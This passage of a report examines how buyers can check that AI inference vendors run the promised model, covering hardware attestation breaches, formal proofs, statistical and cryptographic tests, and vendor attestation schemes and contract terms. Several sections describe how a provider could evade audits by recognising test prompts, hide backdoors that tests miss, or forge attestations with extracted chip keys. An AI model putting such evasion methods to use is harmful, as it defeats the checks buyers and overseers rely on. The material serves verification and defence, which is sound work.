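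Such reviews can miss flaws. Miller describes one in Venice's encryption that would have let an insider at Venice substitute their own key and read the answers. Four volunteer reviews from March onward, one by Miller and two by Bednar, overlooked it before the researcher KTibow reported it in November. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software underneath these services, by zkSecurity in 2025. "Open source and attested" means that people can look for problems, so a buyer should also ask who has done so.

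### Two break-ins in November 2026

Phala runs models only in protected environments, yet in November 2026 it disclosed that an attacker had been able to read customers' requests. Kang stresses that the protective hardware worked as designed. The failure was in how Phala had set up its service. The breached server was running in a developer bypass mode, according to Miller, and the attacker also broke into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected environment.

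Researchers had uncovered the leak by planting fake secrets in prompts and waiting for someone to use them. OpenRouter announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three providers after the research, but did not name them. Miller believes Phala was one. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, and the traffic stopped after 11 November.

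Phala's customers had some warning. Bednar published the finding about the development software in August, and the open-source developer Steve Phillips had also reported production traffic passing through software in bypass mode. *Is private inference real yet?*, a website that checks providers' attestations daily, gave Phala's service the lower of two grades because it failed the requirement to have no backdoors or debugging paths. Software that sent data only to an approved production version should have stopped customers' requests from reaching the server.

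NEAR AI, which had the higher grade on the same website, failed in a different way. It ran SGLang, a widely used open-source model server, inside the protected environment. SGLang has a control route for updating the weights, and data sent to that route can run as code. NEAR AI had not set the password that should have protected it. Miller writes that between 6 and 8 November an attacker got past NEAR AI's proxy, reached a control route and ran malicious code.

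NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that the intruder could have observed requests on the server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded the account details of about 100 users from another system.

Checking the measurement would not have helped NEAR AI's customers, because the vulnerable program was the approved one. The machine measures software when it loads, so code that an attacker injects later may leave the measurement unchanged. Similarly, the hash tree protects the weight files on disk, but an attacker who controls the model server could in principle replace the weights in memory after the server reads them.

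Outside review nearly prevented the break-in. The company teemoon, which makes an app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing each new version of NEAR AI's software. In August it pointed out that the control routes had no password, but it missed the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy. NEAR AI had published enough for outsiders to find the open route, but nobody closed it.

### Proving what the program will do

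Formal verification addresses flaws in approved programs. Unlike code review or testing on some inputs, a formal proof covers every run of the program that meets the proof's assumptions, and a computer checks each step of the proof. When the chip attests that this program is the one running, the proof shows what the running program can and can't do.

Kang's group has built two systems of this kind. The first, Verity, runs Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights. Its proof establishes that each successful answer depends only on the current request and the approved model, and that the answer returns through the encrypted connection of the client that asked. This rules out a substituted model and a leak from one customer to another. Kang gives the example of a server that reuses memory and reads values left over from Alice's medical query while answering Bob. The answer is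 wrong even though each memory access can be valid.

The second system, Bastion, proves a narrower property of the compiled code of llama2.c, an existing program. The program can't create, change or delete files, and it can write its output only to one private channel. The proof holds for any weights in the layout of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. This helps keep prompts secret, but the proof doesn't establish that the answers are correct, so it would not catch a faulty or substituted model.

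According to Anthropic's design paper, the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. A model with a trillion weights would be over 1,600 times the size of the one Verity runs and about 140 times the size Bastion covers.

The number of weights may not be the main obstacle, since Bastion's proof doesn't depend on their values. A program like SGLang, which serves many customers at once across several GPUs, is far larger and more complicated than llama2.c, and its developers keep changing it. Each change to code the proof covers may require a new proof. A more practical first step for large services might be to prove a few limited properties, such as that no outside request can reach the route that updates the weights. That property would have been enough to stop the attack on NEAR AI.

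Formal verification also does not examine the model itself. Verity could prove that each answer came from the approved weights, but the proof would still hold if those weights contained a backdoor.

### Trusting the chip

Everything so far depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Researchers have published physical attacks that extract such keys from servers. An attacker with an extracted key can sign false reports that pass every check. Manufacturers' security guarantees generally exclude attackers with physical access, though Intel has since announced Platform Ownership Endorsement, which Flashbots' *Mind the Gap* describes as a response to physical attacks.

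The people with physical access to the machine may work for the provider the insurer is trying to check. This is less of a problem if the provider's machines are in another company's data centre, because the two companies would have to cooperate or one would have to break into the other. Flashbots has designed a protocol in which the data centre's operator also vouches for the machine, so a stolen chip key is not enough.

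The signature method is another concern after the cryptographic discoveries of December 2026. Intel's attestation reports have used P-256, one of the curves Valsorda advises moving away from. A buyer should ask the chipmaker, as well as the model's developer, when each will switch to a post-quantum method.

Cryptographic proofs of inference could remove the need to trust the chipmaker. The provider commits to a set of weights, then sends a proof that those weights produced the answer. The buyer can check the proof without seeing the weights, which suits companies that keep their models secret. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented a system called FlashProve in November.

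The main disadvantage is the time a proof takes. According to *FlashProve-Next*, the proving time per GPU is about 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary deployment on eight H100 GPUs takes to read the prompt. At that speed, a provider could perhaps prove an occasional answer for an auditor, but hardly every summary the insurer orders. Another disadvantage is that the proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while ordinary servers use rounded decimals. On long texts the two versions can give different answers, and an honest provider then can't produce a proof.

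A buyer can also get less than it paid for even when the proof is valid. *Hollow-LLM Attack* shows that a provider can commit to weights designed to need very little computation and still produce valid proofs. The buyer therefore has to know what the committed weights are, just as it has to know which model a root hash belongs to.

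## Can a buyer detect a substituted model from its answers?

A buyer can often tell from the answers that a provider is not running the advertised model, but can rarely tell what the provider changed. A careful provider can hide the change altogether.

Vendors are tempted to substitute models because large ones are expensive to run. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and quantising it to one byte per weight halves that. Switching to a model from the same family with 8 billion weights saves much more memory, and the buyer receives plausible text in both cases.

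Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) added a line to the system prompts of three models falsely stating that they were Meta's LLaMA, and the models' answers usually repeated the claim. Without that line, the answers correctly gave the model's family and developer but not its size or precision.

Comparing answers word for word fails too, because models choose words partly at random. Cai and colleagues turned the randomness off and sent 100 questions to several providers and to their own copies of the models, but the answers still never matched exactly. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two almost equally likely words the model picks, and the rest of the answer then differs as well.

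### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare two collections of answers instead. One comes from a trusted copy of the model and the other from the provider. If both come from the same model, answers should be about as similar across the two collections as within each one. The statistic, called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = average of k(r, r′) + average of k(a, a′) − 2 × average of k(r, a)

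where r and r′ are different reference answers, a and a′ are different answers from the provider, and k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token.

Suppose the insurer asks for three words about a claim, three times from each source:

| Reference copy | Provider |
|---|---|
| paid in full | settled in full |
| paid in part | settled in cash |
| paid on time | settled on Friday |

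The first two reference answers share two words, and the other two pairs share one each, so the average is 4/3 shared words per pair. The average for the provider's answers is also 4/3. The nine pairs of one reference answer and one provider answer share six words in total, an average of 2/3. The MMD is therefore 4/3 + 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 4/3.

The insurer can check whether 4/3 is large by shuffling the six answers into new groups of three and recomputing the statistic. There are ten possible groupings, and the real one gives the highest value. That would happen by chance one time in ten, so six answers are too few to accuse anyone.

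Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and collected about ten answers to each. The prompts were fragments of Wikipedia in five languages, which the model had to continue for up to 50 tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models the researchers had quantised or watermarked. It also detected nearly every swap between unrelated models. A smaller model from the same family is the obvious substitute, but swaps within the Llama family were harder to detect. The detection rate was about 75% for some pairs, such as the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

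"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" reports tests from summer 2024 of 31 endpoints, each one of four Llama models served by one of nine companies. The tests had a false-alarm rate of 1% and passed an endpoint if its answers matched those from Meta's weights at either of two common precisions. Eleven endpoints matched neither. Each audit on one set of prompts cost less than a dollar.

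All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. Its version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. But its answers also seemed less varied than the reference answers, which a changed setting could explain. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that Together did not see the results before publication.

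### Later audits

Cai and colleagues found the same test much weaker against a provider that tries to evade it. The test detected quantisation less than 20% of the time on smaller models. It did better on larger ones, but no better than chance once the provider sent only one request in five to the quantised version. Classifiers trained to recognise each model's style also failed to tell a model from its quantised copy, scoring about 50%.

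Log probabilities, the model's estimates of how likely each token was, are much more sensitive to changes in the weights. But to use them, the buyer needs a reference copy of the model and a provider that releases log probabilities, which Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock did not do in March 2025.

The most worrying results concern unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often in countries where the official service is unavailable. Researchers had used these services in 187 academic papers. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through each of the three resellers tested.

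Zhang and colleagues also tried fingerprinting, in which they sent specially chosen questions and used a trained classifier to match the answers to a known model. Of 24 endpoints at those three resellers, 11 failed this test. The researchers treat a match with a different model as evidence of substitution but not proof. Still, a fall in accuracy of more than 46 percentage points is a good reason to stop using a service, whatever the cause.

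Established hosts also differ from the official service, but by less. In *Ventor-QTest*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) sent 12 prompts 50 times each to hosts of a DeepSeek model, asking for a one-token reply. DeepSeek's own service matched the reference, but all six other hosts differed. DeepInfra, which labelled its version as 8-bit, differed least. The size of the difference was only weakly related to scores on a difficult science exam, so a failed test doesn't necessarily mean worse answers.

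A hidden system prompt can produce the same result as a different model. *AgentProv* (2026) describes a simple way to find one by comparing the number of tokens in the request with the number the provider reports. A constant surplus in the reported count means the provider has added text. Five of nine endpoints reached through OpenRouter had a surplus, and the test by Gao and colleagues rejected all five. Those providers may have been running the right weights with extra instructions, so a buyer should check the token count before accusing a provider of switching models.

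### Honest mistakes that look like fraud

Developers of open models have their own reason to check other hosts, because customers blame the model when a host runs it badly. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* tests hosts of its Kimi K2 models with 4,000 requests. It checks whether each host's model calls tools, such as a search engine, on the same requests as the official service does. For the Thinking version, the official service's own repeated runs averaged only 76% agreement, so Moonshot set the pass mark at 73%. In November 2025, two of 13 outside deployments fell below that mark.

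vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* shows how badly a genuine model can do. An engineer ran the real Kimi K2 weights on vLLM, a widely used open-source model server, and got 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 from Moonshot's service. One cause was that vLLM left out the marker that opens the model's turn, so the model carried on the user's text instead of replying. Repairs to the prompt template raised the number of valid calls to about 1,000, with no change to the weights.

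Moonshot's later and broader tool has six parts, including tests of image handling, long answers and programming. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the anomalies users reported came from incorrect settings for how randomly the model chooses words. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, offers a similar tool for its M2 model. These tools help find faults, but Moonshot sells access to its own models and is grading its competitors.

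*KBF* (2026) measures how much the official service's answers vary and flags a reseller as different only if its answers fall outside that range. This reduces false accusations, but a small substitution can go undetected if its answers stay within the range.

### What the answers leave out

All these tests will usually miss a backdoor. If a trigger appears in one request in 100,000, a test with 25 different prompts has about one chance in 4,000 of including it. Repeating each prompt ten times doesn't improve those odds. Careless tampering may still show up, since Gao and colleagues could often detect that someone had fine-tuned a model on code even when they tested it on Wikipedia text. But if the backdoor was already in the developer's release, the reference copy has it too, so the test shows no difference.

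A provider can also recognise the test. It could keep a list of published test prompts, send those to the real model and send everything else to a cheaper one. Secret prompts help only until the provider works out what they look like, and receiving the same odd prompt 50 times would make it suspicious. The insurer would do better to test with ordinary claims spread over several weeks, though Wu and colleagues acknowledge that no test of this kind can defeat a provider that recognises audits perfectly.

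Some models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, and vendors charge for it. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), the hidden tokens often outnumber the visible ones by more than ten to one, and customers can't verify how many there are.

The insurer has no independent reference for a secret model that only its developer runs. It can save the model's answers to a few hundred questions at approval, then ask the same questions each month and compare the answers. This would reveal a large change since approval, but not whether the approved model was the one the developer promised.

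### Proving an answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference keeps the weights secret. The provider commits to them with something like a hash and turns the model's arithmetic into a list of equations. The proof shows that the committed weights satisfy all the equations for this request and this answer. If the buyer demands a proof for every answer, the provider can't occasionally substitute another model undetected, as it might under a statistical test.

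The obstacle is how long the proofs take. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that needed 41 minutes to prove one prediction by an image model with 68 million weights. By 2024, a system called zkLLM could handle a language model with 13 billion weights, but proving a single token added as much as 15 minutes (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Trusting What You Cannot See*). At that rate, proving a 200-token summary of a claim would add 50 hours.

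### Rerunning a sample

Jin and colleagues designed a cheaper system, AFTUNE, which checks a random sample of the work afterwards. A language model is a stack of layers, each of which passes its results to the next, and AFTUNE divides the stack into blocks of a few layers. A check goes like this:

1. The provider publishes a hash of the model before it signs any contract.
2. While answering a request, it saves the numbers that pass between blocks and sends their hashes to the buyer.
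3. The buyer picks a block at random, after the provider can no longer change the hashes.
4. A trusted execution environment on the provider's side loads that block's weights and saved inputs, and checks their hashes.
5. It reruns the block and compares the result with the saved output, allowing for small rounding differences.
6. The buyer learns whether the block passed but never sees the weights.

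The protected environment needs to hold only one block, so the main work can run on ordinary GPUs. The largest model Jin and colleagues tested was Qwen3-14B, with 14 billion weights. With that model and an 8-billion-weight Llama, answers took 4% to 15% longer, each request took up 0.8 to 3.8 megabytes of storage, and a check took 6 to 27 seconds. A provider with a million requests a day would store up to 3.8 terabytes of records daily.

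Suppose a provider sends one request in five to a cheaper model, a rate that was enough to defeat the statistical test. If every substituted answer fails its check, the chance of catching the provider after n checks is 1 − 0.8ⁿ. Fourteen checks give a 96% chance and take just over six minutes at 27 seconds each. If the provider substitutes only one request in 100, the buyer needs about 300 checks for a 95% chance.

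An attacker who wants to change an answer, rather than save money, is harder to catch because they can run most of the model honestly and tamper with a single block. With eight blocks, checking one at random would miss the tampering seven times out of eight.

Rounding is the main weakness. Jin and colleagues found that in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, ordinary rounding errors were large enough to hide malicious changes, so they recommend checking answers with at least 32-bit numbers. This doubles the memory a model needs, and their timings appear to come from the 16-bit format rather than the one they recommend. *ReplayAudit* (2026) mentions a possible remedy called Hawkeye, which exactly reproduces the matrix multiplications of NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. The checker could then tolerate only smaller differences, which would leave an attacker less room to hide changes.

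AFTUNE can also check fine-tuning. Two full training runs drift apart, so it reruns only a few steps at a time from saved values. Training the two language models took 11% to 36% longer with AFTUNE. If the provider skipped half the steps, checking 5% of the blocks would catch it 99.3% of the time. But the records are large. At the measured rate, one pass over the insurer's 40,000 claims would produce roughly 2.6 to 5.9 terabytes.

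Zero-knowledge proofs and AFTUNE both need the provider's cooperation. Like hardware attestation, they don't show which model the weights belong to, so the buyer still has to find that out.

| Method | What the buyer needs | What it detects | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sample test | A trusted copy or endpoint, and about 250 answers from each source | Frequent differences on the test prompts, without their cause | Under $1 per set of prompts |
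| Token count | The model's tokenizer and the provider's reported count | Text added to the request | Almost nothing |
| Fingerprinting | A classifier trained on known models | A likely match with another known model | 3 to 8 requests per check, after about 1,200 to prepare each reference model |
| Developer's test suite | The official service's results | Faulty settings, broken tool calls and loss of ability | About 15 hours on 16 GPUs for Moonshot's full suite |
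| Zero-knowledge proof | A proof from the provider and a commitment to known weights | Any answer that the committed weights did not produce | Up to 15 minutes per token for a 13-billion-weight model in 2024 |
| Recomputation with AFTUNE | The provider's records, a known hash of the model and a trusted execution environment | Substitution or tampering in the blocks checked | Answers 4% to 15% slower and 6 to 27 seconds per check, on models of up to 14 billion weights |

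## What kinds of vendor attestation exist, and what do they say about the model?

Vendor attestations range from a form that an executive signs to a report by an outside auditor. Most of them cover how a company protects its systems in general and never mention the model. A buyer that can't inspect its supplier's servers will usually receive one or more of these:

| Attestation | Who signs | What an outsider examines | Period | Who pays |
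|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attestation | An executive of the supplier | Usually nothing | From the signature until the supplier withdraws it | The supplier, in staff time |
| Security questionnaire | Often nobody; the supplier's staff fill it in | The answers only | The day of the answers | The supplier to answer, the buyer to read |
| SOC 2 type 1 report | An accounting firm | The design of the supplier's security controls | One day | The supplier |
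| SOC 2 type 2 report | An accounting firm | Whether the controls also worked in practice | Usually 3 to 12 months | The supplier |
| ISO 27001 certificate | An accredited certification body | The supplier's system for managing information security | Three years, with yearly checks | The supplier |
| ISO 42001 certificate | An accredited certification body | The supplier's system for managing AI | Three years, with yearly checks | The supplier |

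The supplier chooses and pays the auditor and, within limits, decides which systems the auditor examines. Professional rules and accreditation are meant to keep the auditor independent, but an auditor can still lose the client by being strict.

### The supplier's own word

A good example of self-attestation is the form in CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024). CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, wrote it for companies that sell software to the federal government. The chief executive, or an employee with authority to bind the company, attests "to the best of my knowledge" that the company consistently does four things:

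- It develops software in secure environments, with measures such as multi-factor login and monitoring.
- It makes a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy.
- It keeps provenance records for both, "to the greatest extent feasible".
- It checks for security flaws before each release and has a process for fixing them.

A wilfully false statement in a signed attestation may be a crime. The attestation also binds the company for later versions of the product until the company notifies the agencies that its practices have changed. If the company instead attaches an assessment by an approved outside assessor, nobody at the company needs to sign.

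The form has no item on weights, training data or the model a service is running. If the firm that makes the insurer's claims tool had signed it, the firm would have attested only to how it develops its own code. The base model is a component from another company, so the attestation would not cover how that company made it. The firm would only be promising to take certain precautions with outside components, such as recording where they came from.

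A questionnaire can go into much more detail. Many buyers write their own, but the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud services, has a standard one for AI suppliers called the AI-CAIQ. Suppliers can publish their answers in its public registry and have them scored by an automated service called Valid-AI-ted, which is described in its *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI*. No auditor takes part at this level, and while automated scoring might catch a vague answer, it can't detect a false one that is detailed and confident.

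### SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm gives its opinion on a supplier's controls, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A control is a routine, such as having two engineers approve every change to the live system. A type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date. A type 2 report is much more useful to a buyer because the auditor also tests whether staff followed the controls over several months, and lists the tests and any failures.

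The criteria apply to all service companies and don't mention weights, training data or model substitution. They do require companies to authorise, test and approve changes to software and data. These changes could include new weights if the supplier's controls define them that way.

Even then, the auditor would probably look at only a sample of the changes. Suppose an inference provider made 1,200 changes last year, three of which replaced a model's weights, and the auditor picked 25 changes at random. The chance that the sample included any of the three is about 6%. The auditor would also look for evidence that a change was approved, rather than compare the hash of the running weights with the approved hash.

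The supplier's description of its system sets the boundaries of the audit, and it can leave out subcontractors. The claims-tool firm could have a clean report that excludes the inference provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends that auditors confirm that any SOC 2 or ISO audit covered the training environments, data pipelines and deployment infrastructure. A buyer can check this by reading the system description at the front of the report.

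Dates matter too. A report for January to December 2025 contains nothing about a model that the provider loaded in February 2026.

### ISO certificates

An ISO 27001 certificate shows that a company has a working system for managing information security, in which it assesses its risks, selects controls and reviews the results. The 2022 edition lists 93 possible controls. The company explains in a "statement of applicability" which ones it uses and why it leaves out the rest. Controls on access, logging and changes can protect a model, but none of the 93 is specific to model weights. The certificate is short and doesn't include the auditor's tests, so a buyer should also ask for the statement.

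ISO 42001, published in 2023, applies the same approach to AI. It has controls on data quality, recording where data came from, monitoring AI systems in use, and keeping event logs. It has no controls on hashing or signing weights, so a company could hold both certificates without ever computing a hash of its model.

The Cloud Security Alliance says ISO 42001 certification shows that a management system exists, and it offers its own list of controls to cover what the certificate does not. The Alliance has an interest in presenting the certificate as incomplete, but its description is fair with respect to model weights.

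### The AI Controls Matrix

That list is the AI Controls Matrix, or AICM. Version 1.1 has 247 controls in 18 domains, according to Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, an audit firm's comparison of the two schemes. One domain covers the security of the model itself, and two of its 13 controls deal directly with tampering:

- **MDS-08** requires the provider to hash its saved models regularly and compare the results with earlier hashes. It must do this at least once a year, or after any change of hands.
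- **MDS-09** requires the provider to sign its models and verify the signature whenever a model changes hands or a machine loads it from storage.

The provider needs both MDS-08 and MDS-09. Under MDS-08 alone, an intruder who replaced a file the day after the yearly check could go unnoticed for a year. MDS-09 would expose the replacement the next time a server loaded the file, unless the intruder had also obtained the signing key. The guidelines therefore direct auditors to examine how the provider protects that key. Auditors should also examine how the provider sends hashes to customers, who could write them into their approval records.

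The Cloud Security Alliance recommends keeping logs in append-only or write-once storage "where feasible" and using cryptographic checks on the most important entries. Under its auditing guidelines, auditors also confirm that the logs record when a model is loaded and when the provider switches versions. But the controls for protecting logs don't require an outside witness, so a dishonest provider could still keep two versions of the log.

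None of the model security controls requires the provider to prove to a customer which model answered a request. An auditor can confirm that the provider has a routine for checking signatures, and perhaps watch it work, but between audits the customer relies on the provider to follow it.

Some of the guidelines also don't match their controls. The guidance for model developers under MDS-13, which covers safe file formats for models, describes the duties of a different kind of company. The guidance under IAM-18, which limits the tools an AI agent can reach, is about user consent and revoked identities, so an auditor who followed it literally would never test the control.

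Suppliers show that they comply with the matrix through a programme called STAR for AI. Level 1 is the questionnaire. Level 2 involves an outside auditor, but what the auditor examines has changed since the level was introduced. When Level 2 began in November 2025, a supplier needed an ISO 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. The auditor assessed the supplier for the certificate, which does not cover signed weights, so a supplier's claim to follow MDS-09 was still largely self-reported.

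Under the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (March 2026), certification extends the scope of the ISO audit itself. By late 2026, suppliers could add the matrix to an audit for ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or SOC 2. A buyer who sees a Level 2 badge should therefore ask when the supplier earned it and whether an auditor tested MDS-08 and MDS-09.

### The US federal form, from mandatory to optional

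CISA's form grew out of President Biden's 2021 executive order on cybersecurity. *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), an Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum usually known as M-22-18, required federal agencies to obtain a self-attestation from a software producer before using its product. It covered cloud services as well as installed programs, and directed CISA to write a form that every agency could use. Agencies could also require an outside assessment for critical products.

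A second memorandum, M-23-16, clarified in June 2023 that the requirement applied to the producer of the finished product an agency used, as the law firm blog Inside Government Contracts explains. A developer whose model was a component of someone else's product therefore did not have to attest. The White House approved the form in March 2024, MeriTalk reported, 18 months after the first memorandum.

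The requirement never made it into the federal procurement regulations. The Trump administration withdrew a directive to put it there, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified*. On 23 January 2026, the administration dropped the requirement altogether through memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), which rescinded both earlier memoranda and made each agency responsible for its own policy. Agencies may still use the form but don't have to.

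Vought, Young's successor at OMB, said the old policy imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes that prioritized compliance over genuine security investments". The best argument for this view is that signatures don't fix flaws, and collecting them takes time from people who could. An agency also faces different risks from a payroll system and a calendar app, and M-22-18 neglected insecure hardware. Kevin Greene of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in *SBOM Regs Rolled Back*, argues that flaws come more from the size and complexity of modern software than from a failure to follow an attestation process.

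Some evidence suggests that attestation is a burden for vendors. Ari Schwartz of the law firm Venable told Cybersecurity Dive that companies with many products still had a lot of paperwork, and that some agencies sent extra questions after receiving the form. Some agencies also asked companies to attest to products "well past their end of life", which the companies could not do.

The case for the form is that buyers will ask about security anyway, so they may as well all ask the same thing. Steve Lipner, who heads the software industry group SAFECode, points out in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation* that a supplier could align its development process with one set of practices and have an attestation valid for the whole government. The supplier didn't have to write a document describing its process, and agencies got a consistent baseline without each investigating every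 supplier. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns that, with the mandate gone, suppliers have to follow each agency's own rules.

Lipner seems to have the better argument about the burden on suppliers. CISA estimated that a response would take 3 hours and 20 minutes. A supplier to 24 agencies could in principle send the same response to all of them, whereas 24 different forms of the same length would take 80 hours. But the estimate covers only the paperwork, and Schwartz's account suggests that suppliers didn't get the full time saving even when the form was mandatory.

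The argument about security is harder to settle. Vought's memorandum cites no evidence that the form failed, but it is fair to call the scheme "unproven" because the form was in use for less than two years.

Agencies that buy AI lost little, since the form didn't cover the model. A footnote in M-26-05 may be more useful to them. Under it, a contract that requires a cloud supplier to provide a software bill of materials should specify a bill for the "runtime production environment", meaning the live system and not a test copy. If that bill also listed the models, the agency would at least have the supplier's statement of which one was in use.

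### NIST SP 800-218A

The practices on CISA's form come from NIST's Secure Software Development Framework, which covers software in general. Four months after the form appeared, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024, SP 800-218A) extended the framework to AI, adding much of what the form lacked.

Developers should monitor the integrity of their weights continuously and protect them with measures such as hashes, signatures and approval by more than one person. They should consider preventing all human access to the weights. Before training, they should check the data for signs of poisoning and record where the data came from, noting any of unknown origin. A company that builds on someone else's model should first verify the integrity and provenance of the model and any adapters.

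Booth and colleagues also recommend that developers give buyers hashes or signatures for the model and sign any changes to it. They rate this task medium priority, below protecting weights inside the company, which they rate high. A buyer who downloads the model might reasonably consider the hashes and signatures more important.

The guidance stops before deployment, so it doesn't cover what an inference provider does with the model. Booth and colleagues also stress that it is not a checklist and that organisations should adapt it to their own risks. A supplier that claims to "follow SP 800-218A" may therefore have left out the signatures, and the buyer needs to know which tasks the supplier carries out. The guidance allows a buyer and its suppliers to agree who is responsible for each task and how each of them will attest to it.

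NIST wrote SP 800-218A under a Biden executive order on AI that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but NIST still listed the guidance as final in March 2026. The guidance supplements version 1.1 of the general framework, and NIST released a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025.

### The UK code and the ETSI standard

The UK government published a voluntary code of practice on AI cyber security in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned it into a technical specification that April and into a full European standard, EN 304 223, in December. The standard also draws on earlier guidelines from the British and American cyber security agencies, as techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* notes. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

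ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025) requires developers to release hashes for the model components that they make available to others. The hashes help only buyers who download the weights. It also requires developers to protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk, which is mainly theft.

Developers *shall* document where they obtained public training data. The record should include the web address and time of collection, so that if someone later reports a poisoned page, the developer can check whether the model trained on it.

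ETSI also recommends, but does not require, that developers keep an audit log of changes to system prompts, the kind of change xAI blamed for the Grok incidents. It lets developers decide whether customers may see the log.

Adoption as a European standard does not make EN 304 223 legally binding. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), lists no directive or regulation linked to the standard. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity, but a supplier's claim to meet the standard could still mean only that its own staff checked, so a buyer should ask who did the assessment.

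### Which controls name the model

This table shows what each scheme requires or recommends for the model itself. "None by name" means that a general control could cover the model if the supplier chose to apply it to the model.

| Scheme | Weights | Training data | Model in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA form | None | None | None |
| SOC 2 | None by name | None by name | None by name |
| ISO 27001 | None by name | None by name | None by name |
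| ISO 42001 | None by name | Quality and origin of the data | Monitoring and event logs |
| AI Controls Matrix | Hashes (MDS-08) and signatures (MDS-09) | Security of the datasets used in training (MDS-01) | Signature check at loading (MDS-09) and monitoring of performance (MDS-10) |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Protection (PS.1.3), and hashes or signatures for buyers (PS.2.1) | Protection (PS.1.2), checks for poisoning and records of origin (PW.3) | Out of scope |
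| ETSI EN 304 223 | Hashes for released components | Origin of public data | Notice before updates, and a recommended log of prompt changes |

The last column matters most to a buyer who uses a model through an API, but it contains the weakest evidence. Auditors typically visit once a year, but a provider can switch models between two requests. The most practical entry for such a buyer is ETSI's rule that the company operating the system *shall* tell users before it updates the model, which would give the insurer time to repeat its tests. However, a provider is unlikely to give notice if it is secretly substituting a cheaper model.

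## How can an organisation write an attestation requirement that holds a vendor to account?

A requirement holds a vendor to account if it identifies one exact model, contains a claim that evidence could disprove, and gives the buyer a remedy if the claim is false. The usual audit reports and certificates do little of this for the model itself, so the buyer has to write it into the contract. A usable requirement has nine parts:

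| Part | What to write | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model | A dated version name, and hashes of the weights and the parts around them | The vendor keeps the name and changes the files |
| Testable claim | A statement that a check could prove false | The two sides argue about what the words meant |
| Evidence | The signature, log entries, hardware report or audit test behind the claim | The buyer has only the vendor's word |
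| Period | Start and end dates | A statement from January seems to cover a model loaded in February |
| Named signatory | An executive with authority to bind the company | A salesperson signs, and the company disowns the statement |
| Notice | Days before a planned change and hours after an incident | The buyer finds out from its own users |
| Subcontractors | The same duties for every company that can change the model | The vendor's statement is true, but its inference provider switched models |
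| Right to test | The buyer's own tests, on the live service | The vendor prepares a special copy for the test |
| Remedy | Suspension, termination and money | Breaking the promise costs nothing |

A contract for "the latest version" of a model lets the vendor switch models without breaching it. Some developers put a release date in the model's name, as in Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, and a contract can specify the dated name. But an operator could still change the system prompt or numerical precision without changing the name.

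A vendor has to give notice early enough for the buyer to act on it. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire that model on 30 November, 61 days later. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) points out that OpenAI planned to shut down its Evals testing tool on the same day. A buyer who tested models with that tool would have had to rebuild the tests before testing the replacement. The paper advises buyers to keep their own tests so that they can use the notice period to evaluate the new model.

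### The US government's clause

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing contracts for federal agencies, adopted a clause of this kind in autumn 2026. It had published a first draft in March and a second in June. The clause took effect on 19 October as a deviation from GSA's normal regulations, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The main duties that bear on changes to the model are these:

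- The contractor must report any material change that makes answers worse or less truthful, or weakens the guardrails, within seven calendar days of identifying it. The report has to describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found.
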